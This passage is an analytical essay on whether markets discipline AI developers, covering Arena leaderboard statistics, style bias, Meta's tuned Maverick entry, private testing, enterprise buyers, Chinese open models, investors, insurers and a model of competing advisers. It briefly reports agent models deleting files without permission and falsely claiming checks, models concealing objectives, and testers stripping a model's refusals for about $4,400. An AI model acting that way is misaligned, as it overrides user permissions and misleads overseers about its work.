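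A visitor to the site types any prompt and gets two answers side by side, from models that Arena has chosen. She can continue the conversation for several turns. Then she votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns which models she was judging only after she votes.

A public leaderboard based on votes could strengthen market discipline by sparing customers the work of comparing assistants themselves, but only if the people voting reward qualities that customers would want on reflection.

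### From votes to scores

Arena can't just count wins, because a model that faced only weak opponents would look strong. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives every AI model a strength and finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes together. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Arena then converts each model's strength into points, on a scale where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The chance that a voter prefers the stronger model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)), which is about 64 per cent for a gap of 100 points.

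Gaps near the top of the leaderboard are small. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-place model won 58 per cent of the time against the model in 20th, a gap of about 56 points. A user comparing the two would therefore still prefer the 20th model's answer about four times in ten.

The Bradley-Terry method assumes that everybody is judging the same underlying strength, but people want different things from an assistant. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier proof that when tastes differ, the method amounts to a Borda count, an election rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets three points, her second two and her last one, and the candidate with the most points wins.

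In an invented example, 60 of 100 users rank three assistants in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Assistant A gets 220 points, B gets 240 and C gets 140. B comes first, although 60 per cent of users prefer A to B. If C drops off the list, A beats B by 60 votes to 40. So the order of two models on a leaderboard can depend on which other models are there, even if nobody's opinion of those two has changed. (The example assumes that the site compares every pair equally often, which Arena doesn't do.)

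The Borda winner, B, might suit an employer who has to pick one assistant for a whole office, because nobody ranks it last. But a customer choosing for herself has no reason to accept a compromise, and most customers in this example would be better off with A.

### What wins a vote

Voters see how an answer looks before they can tell whether it is right. In 2024 researchers adjusted Arena's ranking for the length and formatting of answers, and the order of the models changed. They couldn't determine whether style was misleading voters or whether voters were correctly treating good organization as a sign of a good answer.

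In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a similar site that the French government runs, leaving out ties. For each vote, they measured how the two answers differed in formatting, length and language, and estimated how strongly each difference was associated with winning after allowing for which models wrote the answers. The table shows some results for a difference of one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers.

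| The answer has | Change in its odds of winning | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| More headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| More emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |

Even small effects like these can change the rankings, because the gaps between leading models are also small. Raising the odds of winning by 11 per cent adds about 18 points, a third of the gap between first and 20th place on Arena. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French ranking for formatting alone, one model from the French company Mistral fell from third place to 24th, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for all the features they measured moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

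Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and style-adjusted rankings with outside tests and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. Removing the effect of style can also remove some of the quality, because a longer answer may be more complete, and a writer who understands a subject may also organize it well. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the two rankings side by side.

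Style also doesn't explain most votes. Even when given all the features and the identity of both AI models, the statistical model correctly predicted the winner in only 64 per cent of the contests it was fitted to. The rest depends on the content of the answers, the voter's taste and chance.

Rankings also depend on what voters ask. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30 per cent of the prompts concerned programming. Models' positions changed from topic to topic, so the overall ranking suits a programmer better than someone who wants help with a tenancy dispute. Voters also picked a winner for 79 per cent of the more than 1,000 bare greetings, such as "hi there", even though the answers often barely differed. Greetings were under 1 per cent of the prompts, so they can't have distorted the ranking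 much, but they show how readily people express a preference.

The harshest criticism comes from Surge AI, a company that sells human judgments of AI answers and therefore competes with Arena. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a nine-inch round cake pan was the same size as a nine-by-thirteen-inch rectangular one, although the rectangular pan is nearly twice as large. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, and if it favoured doubtful ones, the 52 per cent figure means little. Still, the voter apparently missed a cake pan mistake that a minute's arithmetic could have caught.

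### A version made for the voters

In early April 2025, a few weeks before the GPT-4o update, Meta released the Llama 4 family of models. One of them, Maverick, went straight to second place on the leaderboard. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this confused users, who didn't think it was better than models ranked below it.

Meta had entered a different version of the model, "optimized for conversationality," that the public couldn't download. In an example from Surge, this version was asked what time it was and produced a bulleted list with bold text and emoji that never answered the question. In an April 8 statement that Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

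OpenAI at least gave its customers the version that users had preferred in testing. Meta gave leaderboard voters one version of Maverick and its customers another, so anyone who chose Maverick for its rank didn't get the model that had earned it. If Meta meant to deceive people, it didn't work for long, because they could try the public model and see that it was worse. Skipping a safety test would be easier to get away with than this kind of substitution.

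### Testing in private

Three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of about two million Arena votes on 243 models. They found that Arena had let some large developers test many unreleased versions of their models on its voters without announcing it, and then publish only the one they preferred. Meta had tested 27 in a single month before launching Llama 4.

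Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates quality even if every version is equally good. Luck typically shifts a score based on 2,000 votes by about 8 points. If a developer tests 27 identical models with 2,000 votes each, the highest score will be about 16 points too high. When Singh and colleagues entered identical copies of a model, one finished several places above another.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers had unequal access to data. Models from OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4 and 19.2 per cent of the data on the site, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download received 29.7 per cent between them. The site showed the large companies' models more often and retired fewer of them. This matters because developers can train on the prompts and votes they collect. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70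 per cent, its win rate on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The gain shows that a model can learn what Arena's voters like, but not that it improved at anything else.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because Arena seemed to be showing their model too rarely. They acknowledge this, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted the paper.

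LMArena replied that every developer may test several versions, and that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The Maverick entry had recently been an exception. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena also promised to mark retired models and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to treat its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three versions at a time and a ban on withdrawing scores.

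The company argued that fresh votes quickly remove the effect of lucky testing. This is largely right about luck. If old and new votes count equally, 2,000 new ones cut the 16 points to 8, and 18,000 cut them to less than 2. But a developer's versions aren't identical. If it tries 27 and keeps the one voters like best, it ends up with a model that voters do like more, and fresh votes will confirm that. Willison (2025), a software developer, complained in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that Arena's first reply had skipped over developers' freedom to choose among versions. He wanted a footnote beside each leading model showing how many versions its developer had tried.

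For a developer, private testing on Arena is much like the opinion polls that Maskin and Tirole's official buys.

### The leaderboard as an election

Hays and colleagues have since proved that a developer with a chance of coming first on Arena can improve that chance by openly entering several near-identical models. Each entry collects its own votes, and chance affects each score separately, whereas two similar candidates in an ordinary election tend to split the vote and both suffer. The result holds even for ideal voters who all agree about which model is better.

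The proposed remedy is to make each developer rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest score among them, so a developer gains nothing when one copy of a model scores high by luck. In simulations, this also made the overall ranking more accurate.

Fleisig and colleagues simulated three kinds of deliberate manipulation, two of them familiar from the theory of elections, on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, and described defences. Each kind could lift a model by as many as 15 to 20 places, and all three together by as many as 45. A rise of two or three places required interference with under 2 per cent of the votes. The simulations used old data and don't show that anybody has rigged the live site. Still, only 56 points separate first place from 20th, so a little cheating, a small change in the mix of prompts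 or chance can reorder the top of the list.

Even when developers compete honestly for votes, aiming at the same scoreboard may leave customers with a choice of near-identical assistants. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, using Arena ratings for 422 models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-placed model shrank by 53 per cent, and its advantage over the 50th by 66 per cent. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every additional ten points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release gained about five more points there.

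The models still kept some differences. For example, Cohere's models stayed relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic's stayed relatively weak in general English prompts. These differences grew at first and have since narrowed. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused any of this, and developers would probably have copied one another's advances even without it.

When competition is close, customers lose less by leaving because the next-best assistant is nearly as good, but developers also have more reason to pander.

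### Voters who become harder to please

Arena's ranking shows which models are ahead, but it can't show whether any model is good. If every model's score rose by 100 points, the formula would predict the same votes. If all developers cut the same corner and their models' answers got equally worse, the ranking would stay the same.

The "both are bad" button records dissatisfaction, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used it in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to test whether people's standards change. They studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged about 17 per cent over the period. Rejections rose for all fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

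Individual voters became harsher, as far as the researchers could track them by network address. People who first voted in 2024 were also harsher from the start than those who started in 2023. The results held when the researchers controlled for changes in the prompts and the site's design. Yet when voters did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the beginning.

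An average model from August 2024 would have beaten one from May 2023 about 78 per cent of the time, but voters on the site rejected both answers slightly more often in the last month of the data (20.6 per cent) than in the first (19.4 per cent). Chen and colleagues explain this by saying that as people get used to better AI elsewhere, they stop accepting answers that once impressed them.

The data stop in 2024, and standards may have risen more slowly since. If they are still rising, customers will give lower ratings to a product that stays the same. This pushes developers to improve, but only in the qualities people notice while reading an answer. Rising standards also make a drop in ratings harder to interpret, because the company may have damaged its product or its customers may have tried a better one.

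### Who pays, and who follows the ranking

Arena became a company in April 2025 and that September launched a paid service that evaluates models for AI developers and other businesses. The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) reports that the service was earning about $30 million a year by January 2026, when investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion, and more than $100 million a year by June. In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

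Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. No published evidence shows that paying improves a model's rank, and anonymous voting makes favouritism harder. But Arena also decides how often each model appears, how many versions a developer may test and when a model retires. Singh and colleagues found that these decisions favoured the largest developers before the paid service existed, so that favouritism can't have been a reward for buying it. The new revenue gives Arena a further reason to keep large developers happy.

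It also gives Arena something to lose. A ranking that buyers distrusted would be worth little to the developers who quote it. Arena also has competitors, including a leaderboard from the data company Scale AI that aims to better represent different languages and professions. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a profitable ranking company has a reason to stay honest as long as people are likely to catch it cheating. Outsiders caught the private testing, but only after Cohere's researchers, who had an interest of their own, spent months investigating.

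It is less clear how much customers follow the ranking. Hays and colleagues cite reports that consumers, investors and developers treat it as a credible signal. Raman and colleagues matched Arena's scores with usage on OpenRouter and found that models within 150 points of the leader handled 70 per cent of the usage the researchers could match. But this is a broad group, since voters prefer the leader to a model 150 points behind it about 70 per cent of the time. Good models would also attract both votes and customers even if nobody looked at the leaderboard.

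In late April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on Arena, yet it was the most used model of the month on OpenRouter. Willison, who used the model daily, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that OpenRouter's usage table might make a better ranking, because its users have real work to do and a reason to choose well. The usage table is closer to Mises's market democracy, in which people vote by spending, and it has the same weakness, because a single large customer could reorder the list by switching models. On Arena, each vote counts about the same.

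### What a blind vote can show

Arena's defenders have good arguments. Anonymous answers remove the advantage of a famous name, which Zou's survey suggests is considerable. People choose their own prompts, and new ones arrive every day, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers. Fixed tests lack this protection, and they can't show whether people like using a model, which customers may reasonably want to know.

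The votes aren't random, either. Chen and colleagues found that people kept preferring the same models even as they grew more critical. If the ranking reflected only fashion, it would be hard to explain why unchanged models stayed in the same order.

An Arena voter has less at stake than a customer. She judges an answer soon after reading it, needn't act on it and may never return. She can't change her vote if the advice later turns out badly. She is also unlikely to reward accuracy on a subject she doesn't know, and if she likes being told she is right, she can vote for the answer that agrees with her.

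Arena has begun to correct for some of this. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes. Earlier, in March, it tested more than 80 models on questions with false or meaningless premises and counted how often each one clearly objected. The rates ranged from 2 to 91 per cent. A customer who wants an assistant that will challenge her could learn more from these results than from a model's leaderboard rank.

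Votes give developers almost no reason to prevent rare, serious failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 contests, and the voter always notices and votes against it. If the contests are otherwise even, this lowers the model's rating by about 0.03 points. Wrongly refusing one request in 200, and losing each of those votes, lowers it by about 1.7 points, or 50 times as much. Neither drop would be visible on the leaderboard, but a developer that trained for votes would be pushed much harder to reduce refusals than to reduce dangerous answers. In practice the imbalance is worse, because a person who asks for dangerous help may vote for the model that provides it.

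Measuring safety therefore means looking at what models do, whether or not their users object. Arena moved in this direction in October 2026 with its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they worked as agents on real tasks. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't made. Users would want to know about both, but they may not notice a false claim about a check unless they repeat it themselves.

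xAI's Grok 4.7 was among the highest-scoring models in Arena's index, three months after the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had given xAI an F overall. These results don't contradict each other, because Arena measured how a model behaved while people were using it and the reviewers graded the company's own precautions.

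## Do large buyers and investors impose stricter discipline than the public?

An Arena voter loses nothing by choosing the worse answer. A bank that uses an unreliable model to advise customers may have to compensate them for misleading advice, so it has good reason to test the model first. An investor with a billion dollars in the developer has even more at stake.

Large buyers and investors also have powers that ordinary subscribers lack. A bank employs specialists who can test a model on the bank's own documents. Its contract can allow the bank to inspect the developer's security records and to leave early if the developer breaks a promise. In the earlier example, the right to inspect would raise q, the chance of discovering carelessness, and the right to leave would make the bank's threat believable. Investors with board seats see reports that outsiders don't, and can vote to dismiss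 the chief executive.

But buyers and investors use these powers for their own ends. When a fraudster uses the same model to write letters, the bank bears little of the harm. The bank may even want fewer safeguards, since its work is held up whenever the model wrongly refuses a request. Investors want a return, and safety testing takes money and time.

### What business buyers ask for

Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 3,003 US managers who influence business decisions. The table gives answers from managers at companies with at least 5,000 employees and at those with 1,000 to 4,999. The last two columns cover only companies that had changed their AI tools in the past year.

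| Consideration | Very important in choosing (5,000+) | Major reason for the change (5,000+) | Major reason for the change (1,000–4,999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the model's output | 78% | 49% | 65% |
| Security, privacy and data handling | 75% | 48% | 65% |
| Total cost | 52% | 22% | 28% |

In the survey, cost ranked eighth of 12 factors at the largest companies. If managers act as they say, a developer that leaks its clients' records will lose large buyers' business. But the "security" they care about is mainly that of their own data. The survey's written summary names five of the 12 factors, and the developer's safety record isn't among them. Managers may also overstate their concern for security because it sounds more responsible than saving money.

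Large buyers also punish developers who fall behind. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at very large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic had gained more ground than any other leading developer since May 2025, and three quarters of its customers were using its newest models. The paper concludes that developers win customers through research. The firm didn't choose the executives at random. It also invests in OpenAI, but that bias is unlikely to explain a finding that favours OpenAI's rival.

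Some buyers protect themselves with an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover their losses. Anthropic has disclosed indemnities with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An indemnity gives the buyer less reason to check the model and the developer more reason to be careful. Since the developer knows far more about the model, this could work better than the threat to leave, which depends on the buyer discovering carelessness. But someone still has to discover the loss, and a typical indemnity covers only the harm that reaches the buyer.

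The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how business customers can respond to a safety failure without punishing anyone. OpenAI said it had deliberately reduced some restrictions on the models involved for a test. In *OpenAI Hugging Face Hack Shows Autonomous Threats Are ‘No Longer Theoretical’* (Alspach, 2026), executives at two large technology consultancies concluded that companies shouldn't deploy AI without proper security and governance. A client that follows this advice buys better controls, perhaps from the same consultancies, and keeps its contract with OpenAI. No large customer seems to have announced that it was leaving over the incident, though companies seldom announce such decisions.

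### Cheap models from China

Surveys record what buyers say they value, but a November 20 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) gives some evidence of what they do. It covers Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. The committees' Republican chairmen conclude that American businesses are adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

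Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the three companies that the committees examined. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's users learned this only after an independent developer identified it.

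The committees chose these companies because they used Chinese models, so the cases can't show how common the practice is. Bot Mutiny cites the report's broader figure that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since a company may test a model for an hour and delete it.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert, goes further than the evidence when he says that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (quoted in Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Airbnb runs the models on servers in the United States. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. DoorDash told them that replacing one model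 embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could move most other uses almost at once. Both companies may have applied the security test from the Morning Consult survey and decided that the models passed.

The companies had less reason to consider what happens to everybody else. A new model from another Chinese developer, Zhipu, can build complete cyberattacks by itself. It refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests at first, but testers cut the refusal rate to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. The victims of an attack would have no connection with a food delivery company that had downloaded the model to sort its inventory.

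These buyers also have no payments to withhold from the Chinese developers. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid one, so Alibaba would lose no revenue if Airbnb stopped using Qwen. By choosing free models, these buyers put pressure on American developers to cut their prices, which by Klein and Leffler's reasoning can make those developers less careful. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so buyers may start paying the Chinese developers and could then threaten to stop.

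The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, describes the danger as a choice between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If companies face that choice, many will pay for safety only as far as it protects them.

### Governments as customers

A government might be the ideal strict customer, because it also answers to people who aren't customers, whom private buyers can ignore. It can make independent tests, incident reports or access for inspectors a condition of sale. Other customers would usually benefit too, since they use the same model.

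But a department buys a model to do its own job, and it can use the same leverage to demand weaker limits, as the Pentagon did when it insisted on "any lawful use". Losing a government customer can also frighten private ones. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon may lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

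The House chairmen want to use government purchasing against Chinese models, which they recommend barring from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's users would have known what they were buying. The ban would depend mainly on a model's origin, so an American model with equally weak safeguards could still be used. Government buyers can therefore penalize companies for carelessness, caution or nationality, depending on who writes the rules.

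### When OpenAI's investors helped overrule its board

Investors had their clearest chance to take sides after November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and investors had no seats on it. The company had told them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

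Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and many employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Other investors also pressed for his return. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of its members left.

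It is unclear whether this was a case of investors defeating caution, as people often describe it. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is better evidence of the power that staff and funders had over the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but standing by that decision would have left it in charge of a company without staff or a willing source of money.

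Investors later asked for changes to OpenAI's structure. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round, but reserved the right to shrink it to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. That October, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider a public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the new corporation's directors.

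### What moves the share price

OpenAI still depends on investors. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the company's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, so at the same pace it would need roughly $44 billion a year from investors or savings. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months. A failed funding round would therefore threaten OpenAI more than a boycott of the size it faced in March.

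Anthropic depends less on its investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating profit at about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11 per cent. Revenue had grown 45 per cent in three months, yet by his estimate prediction markets, where people bet on future events, marked the company down by about 4 per cent on the news. Mowshowitz blames the slower growth on models that were less useful in practice than rivals' and on problems with how one of them retained data. Investors were reacting to the slower growth, and they cared about its causes only because those had reduced sales.

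AI shares fell sharply that autumn, and the Nasdaq index lost 5.5 per cent on November 5. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, about the returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. None of these worries was about dangerous models. OpenAI put off its listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, 2026). Other technology companies also held back because of nervousness about the AI market, which left Anthropic as the only one still planning to list that season (KSL, *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, 2026).

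Anthropic had warned investors in unusually strong terms. Nolan reports that 94 pages of its roughly 300-page filing describe risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also tells investors that its models do a growing share of its safety research, that a misaligned model could undermine that work, and that models have become better at concealing their objectives.

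A prospectus warns investors about risks to their money, and disclosing a risk makes it harder for shareholders to sue the company if that risk comes true. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little in the filing about the risks to everyone else. But customers can read the filing too, and it includes facts a company would be unlikely to put in an advertisement.

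The warnings didn't deter buyers. Anthropic (2026) had expected to sell the shares for $70 to $78. They closed their first day of trading, November 19, at just over $97, up 17% (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies an offer price of about $83. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Investors may have considered the risks and still found the shares worth buying. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does to others.

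By November 30, within days of the listing, Anthropic had postponed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). Shares in other AI companies were also falling, so a fall in Anthropic's share price would show that investors punish delay only if its shares fell further than the others. Mandatory checks would reduce what Anthropic's shareholders lose from a delay, because rivals would have to wait too.

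### Investors who might want more caution

Some investors have a financial reason to want caution. Large pension and index funds own a little of almost every listed company, so they bear some of the damage that one company does to others. Suppose a delay costs a developer $2 billion in profit but removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost other listed companies $5 trillion. A fund that owns 1 per cent of every company loses $20 million on the developer and expects to save $50 million on its other holdings. If a rival developer earns the lost profit instead, the fund gets its share of that too.

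Funds haven't pressed this argument very hard. At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2023, about 21 per cent of votes backed a request for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. A few months later, about 37 per cent of votes at Apple backed a request for a report on how the company uses AI. Both requests failed, and neither asked the company to do more than disclose information. Fund managers whose clients judge them by this year's returns may also care little about an accident that will probably never happen.

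A few investors have chosen a developer partly for its caution. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on catastrophic risks, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, partly because he expected its founders to be careful. As a company grows, such investors supply a smaller share of its money.

### Owners who cannot dismiss the managers

Anthropic has tried to limit what later investors can demand. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors. On other matters, the seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, so public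 investors can't outvote them even by voting together.

This protects the managers from investors who want them to cut corners, but also from investors who want more care. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Delaware law lets only stockholders sue to enforce the duty to balance interests, so the outsiders that duty covers can't sue.

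In terms of the election models, Anthropic has weakened the threat of dismissal and is asking people to trust that its founders are good types. That is a reasonable exchange if they are, since the threat would mostly have punished them for being slow. If they aren't, or if they change, public investors can only sell their shares. Selling still has some effect, because a lower share price makes raising money more expensive and makes employees who own shares poorer. Anthropic expects to need a great deal of money. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, several times the cash it has raised.

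### Insurers

Insurers have a direct reason to demand caution because they pay when something goes wrong. An insurer that charges less for buildings with sprinklers encourages owners to install them, and lower premiums for well-tested AI models could likewise encourage testing.

So far, most insurers have tried to avoid the risk instead. In July, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that they were preparing to exclude AI from their policies. By November, exclusions were spreading through policies that cover businesses for injuring the public or making professional mistakes, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Insurers remain divided, and many policies don't mention AI, which leaves customers to argue about cover after a loss (Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming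 AI is covered*).

When insurers exclude AI losses from their policies, they use exit without voice, because an exclusion doesn't tell a developer what to improve. Exclusions can still make business buyers more careful. Suppose AI mistakes cost a business $100,000 a year and a better model would halve them. If insurance paid 80 per cent of the losses and the premium stayed the same, switching would save the business $10,000 a year. Without insurance, it would save $50,000. But an uninsured business might also decide not to use AI. To reduce that risk, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build up the insurance market.

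Insurers have even less influence over the worst accidents. Anthropic tells investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers adds that the company's insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that insuring its directors is becoming more expensive. That increase may reflect the company's size and the number of lawsuits against it as much as any judgment about safety.

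Some newcomers do make cover depend on precautions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. This resembles the sprinkler discount, but it covers ordinary business losses, such as leaked data or an agent's costly mistake.

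## Can rivalry between flawed providers still serve users well?

Large buyers, investors and insurers press AI companies mostly for their own purposes, and the companies have their own purposes too, so an ordinary user may have nobody on her side. She could still do well if the companies trying to influence her want different things, much as a judge can reach a good verdict after hearing two lawyers who each care only about winning. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) work out when this would happen with AI models.

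### Two advisers with opposite sponsors

In an invented example, a hundred homeowners need new heating. A heat pump suits half of the homes and a gas boiler suits the rest. The owners can't tell which system suits their home, but an AI adviser can. Its developer scores one point whenever an owner buys the right system. A heat-pump maker sponsors the adviser, so the developer also scores two points for every heat pump sold, whoever recommended it.

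Without a rival, this adviser does best by recommending a heat pump to everybody. It scores 50 points for the homes that suit one and 200 for the sales, a total of 250, compared with 200 for honest advice. The owners follow the advice because they have no better information, and half of them buy the wrong system.

Now a second adviser appears, sponsored by a boiler maker and scored the same way for boilers. The owners try both and use whichever is right more often. The boiler adviser can win them over by being slightly more accurate than its rival while keeping most of its slant, recommending boilers to the 50 homes that suit them and to 40 of the others. The heat-pump adviser can then win the owners back the same way.

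| Adviser in use | Homes that get the right system | Heat pumps sold | Boilers sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-pump adviser, no rival | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Boiler adviser | 60 | 10 | 90 |
| Heat-pump adviser | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| Boiler adviser | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Heat-pump adviser | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Either | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Every step raises the score of the adviser that takes it. Even at the last step, the boiler adviser's score rises from 170 to 200, because its honest advice sells 50 boilers, while its rival's slanted advice sold only 40. The owners end up with honest advice, even though both advisers would do better by misleading them.

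If heat-pump makers sponsor both advisers, competition doesn't lead either developer to tell owners the truth. Each developer scores 250 when everybody buys a heat pump, no matter whose advice the owners followed. Either could win all the owners by telling them the truth, but its score would drop to 200. Adding more advisers with the same kind of sponsor doesn't change this.

A subscription fee could protect the owners. Suppose each owner also pays one point to whichever adviser she uses. An adviser that is right about one more home than its rival then gains 100 points in fees and loses one point through its extra honesty, so accuracy rises to 100 again. The fee works because advisers fear losing customers, but only if the owners can tell which adviser was right. If they pay the adviser they find more agreeable, advisers earn more by being agreeable.

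### The general result

Collina and colleagues give the user and each developer a score, on a scale from 0 to 1, that depends on what the user does and on the facts of her situation. If u is the user's score and U₁, U₂ and so on are the developers' scores, the condition is that for some choice of weights

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c is always within ε of u.

The weights w are zero or more and add up to 1, and c is a constant. The set of all such mixes is the convex hull of the developers' scores. In the heating example, the plain average of the two developers' scores is the owner's own score plus a constant, so ε is zero. If both developers want to sell heat pumps, every mix of their scores also favours heat pumps, because no weight can be negative.

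If the condition holds, the user's expected score is at most 2ε lower than it would be with a single model that shared her interests perfectly. To see why, suppose it were lower than that. Any developer could then offer the model that a perfectly loyal developer would offer. She would choose it, and the result would be the same whichever developer offered it. In a stable situation no developer gains by doing this, so each likes the present outcome at least as much as that result. But a mix of the developers' preferences is nearly the same as hers, so she must like the present outcome nearly as much too, which contradicts the supposition.

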